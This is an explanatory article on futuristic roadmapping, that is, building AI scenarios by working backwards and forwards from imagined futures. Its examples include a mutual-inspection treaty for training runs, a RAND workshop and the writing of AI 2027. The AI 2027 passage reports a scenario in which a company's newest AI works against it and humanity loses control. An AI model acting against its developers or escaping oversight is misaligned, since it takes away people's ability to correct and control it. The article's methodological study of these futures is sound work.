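# Futuristic roadmapping: building scenarios of AI development backwards and forwards from imagined futures

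## What is futuristic roadmapping?

Futuristic roadmapping is a way of studying how artificial intelligence might develop over the long term. Practitioners imagine a future state of AI and society, work out which steps could lead there from the present, and ask what could come after it. They then have a map of possible routes, with dates and forks. They don't have to believe that any of the routes is likely.

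Suppose a small group in 2026 imagines a country in 2035 where AI does most of what used to be paid work and every adult lives on a monthly payment from a public fund. The group works backwards by asking what must have happened by 2032. By then the fund must own something that yields a great deal of money, perhaps shares in AI companies, and must have a way to pay every adult. So by 2030 parliament must have passed a law giving the fund those shares. The group can then ask who is drafting that law now, and whether anyone measures how much paid work AI already does. It can also work forwards from 2035. If employers no longer need anyone's labour, strikes have no force, and somebody still has to decide how large the payment will be in 2040.

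The imagined 2035 is an *end state*, the future condition from which the work starts. The name is slightly unfortunate, since history continues afterwards. People may want an end state, dread it, or have no view of it. A *scenario* is one coherent account of how events could unfold, though not necessarily a likely one. A *roadmap* places several scenarios on a common timeline between the present and one or more end states.

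A *milestone* is an event on the roadmap defined precisely enough that people can later agree whether it happened. "Every adult resident receives a payment from the fund in December 2032" is a milestone, but "society adapts to automation" is too vague to be one. A *branch point* is a decision, such as the vote on the share law, or an uncertain event, such as a possible stall in AI progress in 2029, whose outcome affects which future follows.

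Other writers use "scenario" more loosely. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), a guide to futures studies, notes that the word can mean either a future state or the development that leads to one. Using "end state" for the former and "scenario" only for the latter avoids much confusion.

### Forecasts, scenarios and routes

People who write about the future of AI often mix up three questions, which *Scenario types and techniques* states as what will happen, what can happen, and how a specific target can be reached.

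A forecaster looking at the income fund wants to know, for example, the probability that parliament passes the law by the end of 2030. A scenario planner describes several versions of 2030, one with the law, one without it and one where AI has stalled, and looks for policies that would work acceptably in all of them. A roadmapper takes the 2035 state as given and asks what it depends on, including whether the law is necessary or a tax could do the same job, and the latest year in which the law could still pass.

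The usual argument for going beyond forecasts is that they become less reliable the further ahead they look. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual from the British Government Office for Science, explains that most forecasting models project historical trends forward. Users can vary an assumption such as GDP growth to get high, medium and low figures. But the model's assumptions about how the whole system works stay fixed, and the model becomes less reliable as the world departs from them. The manual illustrates this with a cone. The line through its middle is the future in which current trends continue, and the range of plausible futures around that line widens every year.

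*Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, by the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods yield reliable predictions about AI, and recommends scenario planning as a complement to forecasting. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, an example of scenario planning, contains five scenarios for the years to 2030 that differ in what the most advanced models can do, who owns them, how safe they are and how people use them.

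Roadmaps are easy to misread as forecasts because they have dates on them. "2030: share law passes" on the group's map means that the law has to pass by 2030 if the country is to reach the 2035 state by this route. The group may think the law has little chance. There is a link between the two kinds of statement, though, and simple probability supplies it. If the law and the first payments are both necessary for the end state, then:

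P(end state) = P(law) × P(payments by 2032, given the law) × P(end state, given both)

With made-up values of 30, 50 and 60 percent, the product is 9 percent. A roadmap can therefore contribute to a forecast, and a long chain of individually plausible steps can be unlikely as a whole. The calculation is valid only if each step is necessary. If a tax could pay for the fund instead, the map needs a second route, and the probability of reaching the imagined future without the share law is added to the 9 percent.

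*Scenario types and techniques* allows one study to mix the types, and futuristic roadmaps nearly always do. Working backwards from an end state, which futures researchers call backcasting, is a way of asking how that state could be reached. Working forwards, from either the present or the end state, is closer to asking what can happen. GO-Science lists backcasting and roadmapping as separate tools, and has users of its roadmapping tool start their first draft from today. In futuristic roadmapping, "roadmapping" covers both directions.

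### Where the label comes from

The term "futuristic roadmapping" comes from GoodAI, a Prague company that set out to build general AI, meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Its founder, Marek Rosa, had made money in video games and put $10 million into the project. In a July 2016 interview, AI Business' *Marek Rosa and GoodAI*, Rosa said the company was writing a "Futuristic Roadmap". He described it as a vision of the future together with "the specific step-by-step plan we will take to get there".

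GoodAI already had a research and development roadmap, a list of skills that a machine would need to reach human-level intelligence, each building on the ones before. The futuristic roadmap was meant to cover what that list left out. Rosa (2016), in *GoodAI One Year Later*, names freedom, ethics, politics and the economy among its subjects, along with risks that might arise on the way, and assigns the work to the company's AI safety team.

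The same post suggested creating an institute to study everybody's roadmaps. GoodAI introduced it as the AI Roadmap Institute on 8 December 2016, at a workshop of the NIPS machine learning conference in Barcelona. Rosa and Feyereisl wrote in *Consolidating the Search for General AI* that its purpose was to collect AI roadmaps, translate them into a common vocabulary and show where they branch and converge. The institute sorted the roadmaps into two categories, described on GoodAI's page *AI Roadmap Institute*. "Research and development" covers how to get to general AI, and "Safety/Futuristic" covers "how to keep humanity safe and the years after general AI is reached".

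The meaning of "futuristic roadmap" broadened within a few months. In July it meant one company's plan for reaching a future it wanted. The institute then used the term for anyone's roadmap about safety or about life after general AI, whether or not its authors liked where it led. A futuristic roadmap can also continue past the point where the machine reaches human level, which is where a research roadmap like GoodAI's stops. This wider sense is more useful, and it suits the institute's later work on a race to build general AI. One scenario in GoodAI's *Roadmapping the AI race to help ensure safe development of AGI* splits into open collaboration and secret development.

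Few people have used the label since. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) tabulates nine tools for the job, from fiction and expert surveys to role-play, but roadmapping is not among them. Much the same practice is common under other names, so a reader who searches only for "futuristic roadmap" will miss most of the work. Convergence Analysis calls it "scenario planning". The blog post *Musings on Scenario Forecasting and AI* uses "scenario forecasting", which blurs the distinction between what may happen and what will. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, prefers "foresight". Its five published scenarios for advanced AI range from a plateau in capabilities to a rapid takeoff driven by self-improving systems, and they include decision points for policymakers.

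### What it takes from technology roadmapping

Roadmapping, the other half of the name, is much older. According to *Roadmapping for strategy and innovation* (Phaal, 2020), Motorola developed technology roadmapping in the 1970s to keep its research in step with its products, and its first published roadmap looked ten years ahead at car radios. Bob Galvin, who then ran the company, defined a roadmap as "an extended look at the future of a chosen field of inquiry", put together from the knowledge and imagination of the people driving change in it. The method spread first to other technology-heavy fields, especially aerospace and defence. In 1992 the semiconductor industry published the first roadmap for a whole sector. Company roadmaps are usually confidential, but this one was open to anyone, which made the method much more widely known.

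The basic format of a roadmap is a chart with time along the bottom and layers stacked up the side. In *An architectural framework for roadmapping*, Phaal and Muller (2009) describe three broad layers. The top layer covers why to act (trends and goals), the middle covers what to build (products, services or systems), and the bottom covers how to build it (technology, skills, money and partnerships). They recommend dividing the time axis into five parts: the past, about one year ahead, about three, about ten, and a long-term vision. These figures are typical for a firm, but Phaal and Muller have seen software companies look two or three years ahead and energy planners a hundred.

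*Fundamentals of Technology Roadmapping* (Garcia and Bray, 1997), a report from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, uses a fuel-saving car as its example. Both the car and the imagined public fund fit the three layers easily.

| Layer | Fuel-saving car, after Garcia and Bray | Public income in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Why | People need a car that uses less fuel | AI takes over paid work and people need another income |
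| What | A car that does 60 miles per gallon by 2000 and 80 by 2005 | A fund that pays every adult by 2032 |
| How | Materials, engine controls, sensors, simulation | Shares in AI companies, a law by 2030, a payment system |

The layers are useful because they make the roadmapper connect one to another. Phaal and Muller suggest testing a roadmap by picking one issue and tracing it across the chart, from the trends that will create an opportunity, to the product that opportunity will require, to the technology that needs investment now. The chart can be read in two directions. Requirements pull from the distant goals at the top right down to today's resources at the bottom left, and capabilities push the opposite way. A roadmapper who works backwards and then forwards from an end state makes the same two passes over a much larger subject.

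Roadmapping is useful in work on AI futures because scenarios on their own can lose their connection to the present, so that nobody can tell how the world would reach the imagined future or what to do about it today. Roadmapping also has limits. In GO-Science's *The role of Roadmapping in the Futures Toolkit* (2019), Phaal concedes that it is analytically weak and needs other tools beside it. Phaal recommends combining roadmaps with scenarios, based on a practitioner's judgement rather than a trial. Phaal and Muller call research on roadmapping relatively sparse, and base their framework mainly on more than a decade of their own work with industry.

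### No owner, no agreed goal, no known route

On a strict reading, a futuristic roadmap is not a roadmap in the sense meant by the people who built the method. It fails a condition that Garcia and Bray set at the very start, that sponsorship must come from the group that will carry out the plan and benefit from it. Garcia and Bray also avoid the bare word "roadmap", because so many people use it for any kind of plan. Phaal complains of "so-called 'roadmaps'" that ignore the method's origins, and partly blames the fame of the "Roadmap for peace in the Middle East".

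A roadmap needs the support of decision makers, because without it the roadmap may address questions they are not asking and go unused. A Dutch government study of 78 sector-level roadmapping initiatives, summarised by Phaal, similarly concluded that industry should own an industry roadmap from the outset. Nobody owns the future of AI in this way, because the companies and governments that would have to act are numerous and often rivals. A researcher who draws the map can rarely order any of the steps on it. The group with the income fund, for example, has no seats in parliament, so it cannot itself pass the law on its timeline.

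Agreeing on a goal is a further difficulty. GO-Science advises people to use roadmapping once they know their strategic objectives, and Garcia and Bray consider getting participants to agree on a common need the critical step. The chip makers reached agreement by limiting the subject to manufacturing technology, which they all needed, while competing on designs and the products that used them. It is hard to see how to narrow the subject similarly for AI and society as a whole. Shareholders in AI companies and people who have lost their jobs to AI will feel differently about the fund of 2035.

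Futuristic roadmapping avoids this problem by treating the end state as a premise. People who disagree about whether a future is good can still agree on what it would take to get there. They can even start from a future that all of them fear, treat the milestones as warning signs, and ask which ones somebody could still prevent. Garcia and Bray's glossary described something similar nineteen years before GoodAI's label. It says that scenario-based planning lets planners identify several alternative future states and then consider "prerequisites for or consequences of each alternative". But Garcia and Bray gave such scenarios a supporting role, as a way to cope with uncertainty about needs. For the fuel-saving car, planners might consider one scenario with a major oil find and another with an oil shock, then check which needs came up in both.

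The route is also far less certain than it was for semiconductors. The semiconductor roadmap projected that the smallest features on a chip would shrink from 0.5 microns in 1992 to 0.1 in 2007, in three-year steps, and it compared x-rays, electron beams and ion projection as ways to print them. The engineers did not know which method would succeed, but they had one quantity to measure and a short list of candidates. No comparable quantity exists for "people still have political power after AI takes over their work", and nobody has a complete list of ways to bring it about.

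The forks on the two kinds of map differ for the same reason. Garcia and Bray tell companies developing several technologies in parallel to set decision points in advance, when they will declare one the winner or drop it. The company therefore controls the fork and knows when it is coming. On a map of AI futures, many forks are elections, accidents or research breakthroughs, and the mapmakers have to argue for where each one belongs.

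## How do you work backwards from an imagined future?

To work backwards, a group chooses an end state and a year, then asks what must have been true just before. It repeats the question for each answer until it reaches something people could start now. In *Backcasting*, Karl Schroeder has the group carefully describe how the imagined future differs from the present before taking the first step back. A vague description leads to vague steps, because the steps have to bring about those differences.

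### From 2035 back to the present

In one imagined future, which we can call end state E, very large AI training runs in the United States and China start only after mutual inspection by 2035. A training run is the long computation that produces a new AI model.

In that form, E is too vague for anyone to say whether it has happened. "Very large" needs a number, such as an amount of computation that both governments publish. "Inspection" needs a standard too, because a guided tour of a data centre would otherwise count as one. The group might redefine E to mean that before any run above the threshold starts in 2035, inspectors from the other country have checked the operator's description of the run, using methods that can expose a false description.

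The next step is to list what would have to change. In 2026 neither country sends inspectors into the other's data centres. Inspectors have no publicly known, field-tested way to find out what a data centre is computing without also learning commercial or military secrets. Companies in both countries can also refuse to let foreign inspectors in.

Now the group works backwards from 2035. Before runs can wait for inspectors, the two governments must settle who inspects, what inspectors may see and what happens when they object to a run. The governments also need time to train the inspectors and sort out the first visits, some of which will go badly. The group allows about three years for this, so milestone A is an agreement on mutual inspection that is in force by 2032.

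The group then asks what had to be true before A. A government is unlikely to rely on inspections that a cheat could easily fool, so the group adds V, that inspectors have proved their methods in the field by 2030. A fair test would be a trial in working data centres where the operators hide some runs and the inspectors have to find them. A government also cannot promise access to private buildings that it has no power to open, so the group adds L, that both countries have national inspection laws by 2030.

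V and L go side by side on the map because neither depends on the other. For a trial to happen in 2030, a company must agree to host it by 2029 and the equipment must be ready to test by 2028, so somebody has to be building the equipment in 2027.

| Milestone | What has happened | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| E, by 2035 | Very large training runs in both countries start only after mutual inspection | A, and enough trained inspectors |
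| A, by 2032 | An agreement on mutual inspection is in force | V, L, and a reason for both governments to want it |
| V, by 2030 | Inspectors have proved their methods in the field | Equipment to test, and companies willing to host a trial |
| L, by 2030 | Both countries have national inspection laws | Draft laws, and enough support to pass them |

The gaps of two or three years are a judgement call. People take bigger steps over longer periods. For example, the futurist Andy Hines describes a project that worked back from scenarios for 2090 to 2060 and then to 2035. Each step should be short enough for somebody to explain how one state turned into the next.

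### Necessary, sufficient and merely helpful steps

"What must have been true?" is a question about necessary steps. In practice people answer it with anything that would have helped, so a group has to sort the answers afterwards. For a step S and an end state E:

- S is necessary if E cannot happen without it: P(E | not S) = 0.
- S is sufficient if E is certain once S has happened: P(E | S) = 1.
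- S is merely helpful if it makes E more likely, but E could happen without it and could fail with it.

Almost no condition on a map of AI futures is sufficient on its own. With A in force, one government could still hide a run from the inspectors, and E would fail. V and L together don't produce A either, because both countries could have excellent equipment and the right laws but not want a deal. The map therefore needs a reason for both governments to want one, perhaps an accident that frightened them. A gap like this is easy to miss when working backwards, because the group already knows that the agreement came about.

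A condition's date needs to be tested separately from the condition itself. Inspectors need legal access before they can insist on entering a private data centre, but the two governments could sign first and pass the laws in 2031. "L before the visits begin" is therefore close to necessary, whereas "L by 2030" only makes the schedule more comfortable. A could come about without V, because governments sometimes sign agreements that they cannot check. E does require working methods, because the group included them in E's definition, but the proof could arrive as late as 2034. A regular call between the two countries' AI officials would be helpful but not necessary on any schedule.

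### Reaching 2035 without an agreement

The simplest way to test whether a step is necessary is to remove it and try to reach the end state without it. Suppose there is never a formal agreement. In 2031 the American government invites Chinese inspectors to look at one very large run, and says it will invite them again only if China invites American inspectors in return. China does. After a few rounds, each government writes the visits into its own licensing rules, so that no company may start a very large run until the other country's inspectors have visited. By 2035 E holds without a formal agreement. Either government could end the arrangement overnight, but E only concerns runs that start in 2035.

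So the treaty route needs A, but E does not. V and L appear on both routes, which is a good reason to work on them first, but this doesn't prove they are necessary, because another route could do without one of them. For example, the companies might voluntarily let inspectors in to reassure their customers, and then L would not be needed either. Because a single route that omits a step shows the step is unnecessary, proving that a step is necessary takes an argument that covers every route, including those nobody has thought of.

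One plausible chain shows only that somebody can imagine a route to the end state. If each of four steps has three possible predecessors, 81 chains lead there, and the group has examined only one. Links that are plausible individually can also be incompatible. For example, the accident that makes both governments want an agreement might also make American voters furious at the idea of Chinese inspectors, which would prevent L.

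Schroeder found more than one possible route when working back from a world that has overcome semi-authoritarian rule. Schroeder listed nine features of that world, such as a free press, a reformed tax system and free education, then removed one or two at a time to create a series of neighbouring worlds. For each pair of neighbours, Schroeder asked what would make moving to the better world easier for people than staying put. The steps could go in other orders, and Schroeder says people would have to push at least five of them at once. This was one person's exercise for an article, but anyone who draws a timeline has the same problem, because steps on a line look as if they had to come in that order.

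### A quarrel over energy forecasts

The method began in energy policy. In the 1970s, forecasters commonly extrapolated past growth in energy use and concentrated on large fossil and nuclear technologies to meet the demand. Lovins (1976), in *Energy Strategy*, compared two paths the United States might follow over the next 50 years. One resembled federal policy at the time, and the other, the "soft" path, relied on low demand and renewable energy. Quist (2007), in the thesis *Backcasting for a sustainable future*, explains that because future demand depends mainly on current government policy, an analyst can describe a desirable future and work out which policies would lead there. Lovins called this "backwards-looking analysis".

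John Robinson gave backcasting its present name in *Energy backcasting* (1982) and turned it into a procedure. In Quist's summary, the analyst sets objectives, turns them into goals and limits, describes the present system, and states which outside factors the study will take as given. The analyst then builds the scenario and assesses its consequences, revising it if it turns out to be physically inconsistent or harmful. The 1982 version centred on a model of the whole economy in the final year, with a matching energy demand scenario. Robinson wanted to compare how feasible different energy futures were and what each would mean for society and the environment, rather than produce blueprints.

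Robinson (1990), in *Futures under glass*, proposed backcasting for changes over 20 to 100 years and applied it to environment and development problems. Dreborg's *Essence of Backcasting* (1996) then set out when the method is worth using. According to Quist, Dreborg meant it for complex, persistent problems that call for major change, where dominant trends are part of the problem, markets fail to deal with the side effects, and there is enough time for radical alternatives to develop. Dreborg thought that people's sense of what is reasonable can obstruct change, which is a reason to start from a future they would never reach by extrapolating.

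Mutual inspection meets most of these conditions, but E is only nine years away, well below Robinson's range, and a legislature can spend two of those years on one bill. A near end state is easier to picture, but the group may find that the deadline for some step has already passed.

From the early 1990s, Dutch researchers involved companies, officials and public interest groups in backcasting. One project, on sustainable households, planned to do all its backward analysis in a single workshop but ended up doing it over a large part of the project. Quist compared four versions of backcasting, including that one. Two had a separate step for working backwards, which is the step backcasting is named after, but neither named any methods or tools for it. This suggested to Quist that the step was underdeveloped.

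Practitioners have since filled part of the gap. Kishita, Höjer and Quist (2024), in *Consolidating backcasting*, describe one approach for working out what has to change, how, and who has to do it, and another for organising the steps with logic trees. They also counted 753 papers on backcasting from 1973 to 2022, and found that practice varies so much that a reader can learn little about a study from the word alone.

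### When the group fears the end state

Energy researchers built backcasting around desired futures because they wanted to know how to reach futures that current trends would not produce. Quist notes that Robinson also saw it as a way to avoid or anticipate unwanted futures, and Kishita and colleagues allow an undesirable end point too. In both cases, the group asks what would lead to the imagined future, then uses the answers to pursue it if it is desirable, or to avoid or anticipate it if it is not.

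Suppose the group fears a secret race, in which both governments hide their largest training runs from each other in 2035. People need only one complete route to reach E, but to prevent the secret race they have to block every route to it, or find a step that all the routes share. A hidden run, for example, needs many chips that nobody outside the project has counted, so a reliable count of chips could block many routes at once. Necessary steps are therefore more valuable here than they are for a desired future. Overlooking a route is also more dangerous, because it leaves a way into the secret race open, whereas overlooking a route to E means losing an option.

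The search for causes changes too. Reaching E requires somebody to pass the laws and host the trial, but a secret race can come about without anyone wanting it, because the trial ran out of money or because each side took precautions that alarmed the other. So the group has to ask who failed to act and who was busy with something else, as well as who acted.

*Future backwards* describes one of the main workshop methods of the firm Cognitive Edge, in which groups work back from both a good and a bad future. Each group first describes the present in five to seven short statements, then lists the key events that led to it, most recent first. Next, it imagines an impossibly good future and an impossibly bad one, and invents a chain of events back from each. A chain may include one accident or complete surprise. It must end at a real event in the past, not the present, so the two futures may branch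 off at different moments in the group's history.

That rule suits the method's purpose, which is to show how differently people see the same situation. A roadmapper would have to drop it, because a route that diverged from real events in 2019 is no use in 2026. It is easier to borrow the guide's suggestion that the group name two signs that it is on the way to the good future and two that it is on the way to the bad one.

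### The RAND workshop on AI in 2045

*Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day workshop that tried to work backwards from hopeful AI futures. RAND, an American research organisation, and the Long Run Institute held it in Washington on 12 June 2024. The 12 participants included business leaders, financiers, technologists, government staff and two former members of Congress, one from each party. Most already had a connection with one of the organisers.

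The organisers experimented with adding history to backcasting. They worried that people would struggle to imagine changes as large as those AI might bring. They hoped that considering past upheavals would stretch the participants' imagination and keep it realistic.

The participants split into two groups, each with its own version of 2045. RAND adapted the first, "Rising Choir", from a winning entry in a competition held by the group Existential Hope. In this future, an open-source AI tool gathers the opinions of billions of people and makes direct democracy possible at every level. Two robots per person do more than 95 percent of daily tasks, and the world economy has grown twentyfold. RAND staff wrote the second, "The Singularis", as a less decentralised counterpart, in which AI-enhanced and unenhanced people live in harmony and everyone works ten hours a week.

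Each group had to imagine that it had written a best-seller in 2045 about how AI, to everyone's surprise, had made this good world possible. The group had to explain what the key actions were between 2025 and 2030, how later events played out, and which surprises helped or got in the way. After an hour, a journalist who covers AI interviewed a spokesperson from each group as if for the press. Over lunch, staff from the Long Run Institute presented three cases from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries: machines that displaced workers, booms and crashes around technologies such as electricity, and the rise of monopolies. The groups then revised their routes.

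In the morning, the Rising Choir group spent much of its time disputing the scenario. Its members doubted that such a tool would give enough weight to expert knowledge. They also questioned the twentyfold growth, partly because they expected the populations of China and Western Europe to shrink. Growing twentyfold between 2025 and 2045 takes about 16 percent a year. At that steady pace, the economy would be about four and a half times its starting size in 2035, and someone working backwards would have to explain what had produced that growth.

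The Singularis group did sketch a route, in which patients ask for AI enhancements to treat chronic diseases or disabilities, regulators approve them, and the enhancements gradually go far beyond treatment. This led the group to ask who would get the enhancements and who would decide. In the afternoon both groups talked more about institutions, including regulators' lack of technical expertise. The day ended with broad policy themes, including new approaches to antitrust, more flexible regulation and international cooperation. These are sensible, but twelve people could have reached them in an ordinary discussion of AI policy, and the published account contains no dated sequence of steps between 2025 and 2045.

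Lempert and colleagues think the historical cases helped broaden the afternoon discussion, but acknowledge that they did not design the workshop to measure this. Everyone heard the cases and had received a 30-page version beforehand, so even the morning session can't serve as a comparison without the history. After spending an hour on objections, participants might also have taken a wider view in the afternoon without the cases. For future workshops, the organisers suggest surveying participants before and after, analysing what they say, and giving the cases to only some of them for comparison. They would also like participants to write their own scenarios, which might take a second day, and they recommend scenarios with more data behind them and a wider range of participants.

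They also favor working backwards because it limits the number of routes to consider. Branch points multiply as people look further ahead, whereas a group that starts from one specific future has less to keep track of. Schroeder found that the possible earlier steps can also multiply when working backwards. Both observations can be right, because fixing the end state rules out every route that ends somewhere else but doesn't reduce the number that lead there.

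### Hopeful visions without a transition

Many people who write about a good future with AI never take the backward step. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 review on the EA Forum, looks at hopeful writing about the world after AGI (artificial general intelligence). It sorts most of this writing into five overlapping clusters:

- abundance that makes cooperation pay better than conflict
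- a liberal order in which anyone can leave a community they dislike
- a waypoint that keeps options open while people think
- a bargain that leaves humanity a bounded share of the universe
- AI that works out what people would want on reflection

The review's main criticism is that such visions "tend to lack a theory of transition". They describe a stable world but skip the period in which AI is advancing quickly, institutions for cooperation are unfinished and who will hold power is unsettled. In the abundance cluster, for example, fighting over shares may look pointless once everybody is rich. But if countries and companies expect that wealth in ten years, each may try to grab the best position before it arrives. The review calls this a "last scramble" and finds no good account of what would prevent it.

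This is one writer's reading of the field. The review gives no count of how many visions lack a transition, and it draws almost entirely on writing from AI safety, effective altruism, rationalism and analytic philosophy. In *Summary of our workshop on post AGI outcomes*, an organiser of a separate workshop similarly complained that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible trajectory in which human interests survive. At least one possible exception is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the team behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Tremlett (2026), in *AI 2040*, introduced it as a best guess at how humanity should navigate the creation of superintelligence.

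The review also separates visions that specify a destination from those that specify a "generator", meaning a process or set of conditions that should produce good outcomes. The bargain over the universe is a destination, while the liberal order is a generator because its supporters do not say what people will do with their freedom. Working backwards from a generator is harder because there is no finished world to start from, but a group can pick one condition and a date. For example, it could imagine that in 2040 a court has forced a powerful organisation to let somebody leave. The group would first ask how the court got the power to do that, which immediately raises the problem of enforcement, one the review considers major for the liberal cluster.

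### How group exercises go wrong

Schroeder has led backcasting at foresight conferences and calls it "usually a recipe for chaos". Participants describe the end state as if it had always existed, so they never get to the moment when it began. They disagree about what success means, or use the same word for different things. They also skip steps, for example by going from conspiring in a beer hall one year to seizing power the next. Careful definitions prevent some of this. Without a definition of "inspection", a group could agree on A, V and L while half its members had the guided tour in mind.

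Groups also start working forwards without noticing. According to *Future backwards*, the main error when people build the imaginary chains is to pick a turning point and tell the story forwards from it. When listing real events, they tend to jump to something important from long ago and pin it up, skipping whatever came between. The guide suggests imagining a rear-view mirror that shows only the most recent event, so the group has to reverse as far as that event before it can see the one behind it.

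A dominant participant can also settle questions that the whole group should discuss, so the guide tells facilitators to involve everybody in each decision. It also tells them not to offer examples, even when participants ask, and to keep groups from seeing each other's charts until they have finished their own. All this advice comes from experience with workshops, and neither Schroeder nor the guide reports testing it.

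A group can follow every rule and still choose a desired future that is a simple projection of today. To avoid this, New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) advises first exploring a range of possible futures in a separate exercise.

The chain can also stop before it reaches something that somebody will do. Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy argue in *Integrating Backcasting & Decision Analytic Approaches to Policy Formulation* that backcasting often has only a weak link to present policy-making. They propose ending the process with a decision-making method that starts from what the decision makers value. Kishita and colleagues describe five projects, including one in the Netherlands with no clear impact there and another that led only to proposals. They chose the five to illustrate their framework, so the cases are weak evidence of how often backcasting succeeds. In the inspection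 example, a group that has worked back to V should keep going until it can name a company that might host the trial, and then ask that company whether it would.

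## How do you work forwards, and where do the two directions meet?

To work forwards, a group writes down the present situation, asks what each main actor would do next, and works out what happens when they all act at once. The group then repeats the exercise from the resulting situation.

In the inspection example, the group has already worked back from mutual inspection of very large training runs by 2035 (E) to an agreement by 2032 (A), then to proven inspection methods (V) and national inspection laws (L) by 2030. To work forwards, it has to set all of that aside and start from December 2026, when foreign inspectors have no right of entry and no field-tested methods are publicly known.

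Next, the group goes through the actors and asks what each one knows, wants and can do in the next two years. The following moves are invented. The American government wants to know what its own companies are training, so in 2028 it gets a law through Congress that lets its officials inspect very large training runs. The Chinese government passes a similar law for its own officials. The American companies put up with this but successfully lobby for a clause that keeps the findings secret from foreigners. Meanwhile, a few engineers build a prototype that can recognise a training run on one rack of chips in a laboratory.

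The group then combines the moves. The secrecy clause prevents American officials from sharing what they find with Chinese inspectors. The companies were only protecting their business, but they have made A harder to reach. The next step starts from the situation at the end of 2028, which includes two inspection laws, one prototype and a new legal obstacle.

The group could also have had the bill fail in Congress. At each such point, it must either follow the likelier outcome or split the map. It can't split every time, because two possible outcomes a year would give 256 routes after eight years. Most people who work forwards follow one route and mark the forks they want to come back to.

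Always choosing the most likely outcome can produce an unlikely future, though. Suppose every year has a 20 percent chance of a big surprise. A writer who picks the most likely outcome each year will leave out every surprise, but the chance of eight years without one is 0.8⁸, or about 17 percent. A realistic scenario probably needs an accident or a political upset somewhere, even though one is unlikely in any given year.

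### How AI 2027 was written

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) used this method for a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had written a shorter scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. He told Jasmine Sun in an interview that it probably started at a workshop where people wrote short stories about the future of AI, run by a small think tank called AI Impacts.

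For *AI 2027*, the team wrote one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until it reached an ending. It then discarded that draft and repeated the process. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, which are role-playing games about a crisis or a policy problem, and on comments from more than 100 people.

For 2025 and 2026, the team relied heavily on straight-line extrapolation of computing power, algorithms and test scores. This stops working in 2027, because by then the AI systems in the story do much of the research that produces their successors. The team therefore carried an "AI R&D progress multiplier" from one period to the next. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain, the leading company in the story, improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, and by January 2027 it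 has a model that can triple the pace. Faster research produces a better model, which raises the multiplier again.

The multiplier applies only to algorithms, which the team credits with about half of AI progress. The rest comes from more computing power. On the simplest reading, a multiplier of 3 therefore doubles the overall pace (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2). An error in the multiplier carries over into every later period. The team thought the developments it placed in 2027 could plausibly go up to about five times slower or faster.

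Numbers like these also limit what the actors can do, so the writer has to face choices that a vague line like "China tries to catch up" would not raise. In the mid-2026 part of the story, China has about 12 percent of the world's computing power for AI, and its best company is six months behind OpenBrain. Chinese intelligence thinks it could steal OpenBrain's model, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its security. China's leaders can take the current model, or wait for a better one and risk losing the chance to steal one.

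The periods last several months each in 2025 and 2026, one month for much of 2027, and a whole year from 2028, although by then a century has effectively passed for the AI systems in one of the endings. The periods are therefore longest when change is fastest. It is hard to see what else the team could have done, since it compares guessing the strategy of such systems to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

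The main fork comes in October 2027, after evidence emerges that OpenBrain's newest AI is working against the company. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using it. In the ending the team wrote first, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and humanity eventually loses control. The team wrote this ending by following what seemed most plausible, without aiming for a particular outcome. It then went back to the fork and wrote a second ending, based on what would be most likely to leave humans in control. This was partly working backwards, because the team started from a chosen outcome. The second ending took several rewrites. The team doesn't recommend either ending, and says that a roadmap it did recommend would be quite different.

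A forward scenario also has to put its events in particular years. When the team published *AI 2027*, it considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but its members' median estimates were somewhat later. Many readers presumably missed this, since the team added a note in November 2025 to prevent misunderstandings.

### A scenario in 75 minutes

A much quicker version fits on a worksheet called *[Your name]’s AGI scenario*. Participants spend 35 minutes writing about how somebody creates the first AGI, which might include who gets there first, how far behind the others are and whether anyone steals the system. They then spend 40 minutes on what happens afterwards, which might include whether AGI speeds up AI research and what eventually happens to humanity. They are supposed to give their best guess in as much detail as they can, without trying to entertain anyone or prove a point.

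The worksheet has no author's name on it. *Dave Kasten's AGI-by-2027 vignette* has the same two stages and, word for word, the same definition of AGI. Kasten wrote it at The Curve, a conference, in a 90-minute workshop led by Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Jonas Vollmer. The first three also worked on *AI 2027*. The four probably used this worksheet or a version of it, but it's unclear which of them, if any, wrote it.

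In Kasten's scenario, Anthropic creates AGI in early to mid-2027. OpenAI is about three months behind, Meta six and Google nine to twelve. Superintelligence doesn't arrive until about 2037, because it requires an enormous expansion of computing power. Readers disputed this delay most. One commenter could not see what would hold up progress for ten years with so much money and hardware available. Kasten replied that the delay might well be the most mistaken part of the piece, and was added as time was running out, partly to provoke debate.

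The exchange shows why a detailed guess can be useful even when its author doubts it, although provoking debate isn't quite the worksheet's purpose. The commenter would have found little to object to in "Superintelligence might take a while." The exchange also shows a problem with writing a scenario to a deadline, since readers can't tell from the text which dates the author thought about and which the author added in the last five minutes to fill a gap.

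*Scenario forecasting workshop materials and learnings* describes another workshop, which had a way to find where two people's expectations diverge. Participants each wrote a scenario in five stages, from the present to superintelligence, then reviewed each other's work in groups of three. They discussed questions such as when they would expect superintelligence if they saw the scenario come true up to a given stage. Suppose a reviewer answers 2040 after the second stage and 2031 after the third. Something in the third stage brought the reviewer's forecast forward by nine years, and the two can discuss that instead of arguing about the whole future.

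### Letting other people make the moves

Someone writing a scenario alone knows every actor's secrets. When they decide whether China would try to steal a model, they also know how well OpenBrain guards it and what OpenBrain will do next. In a role-play, a different person plays each actor and has to decide with incomplete information while the others are deciding too.

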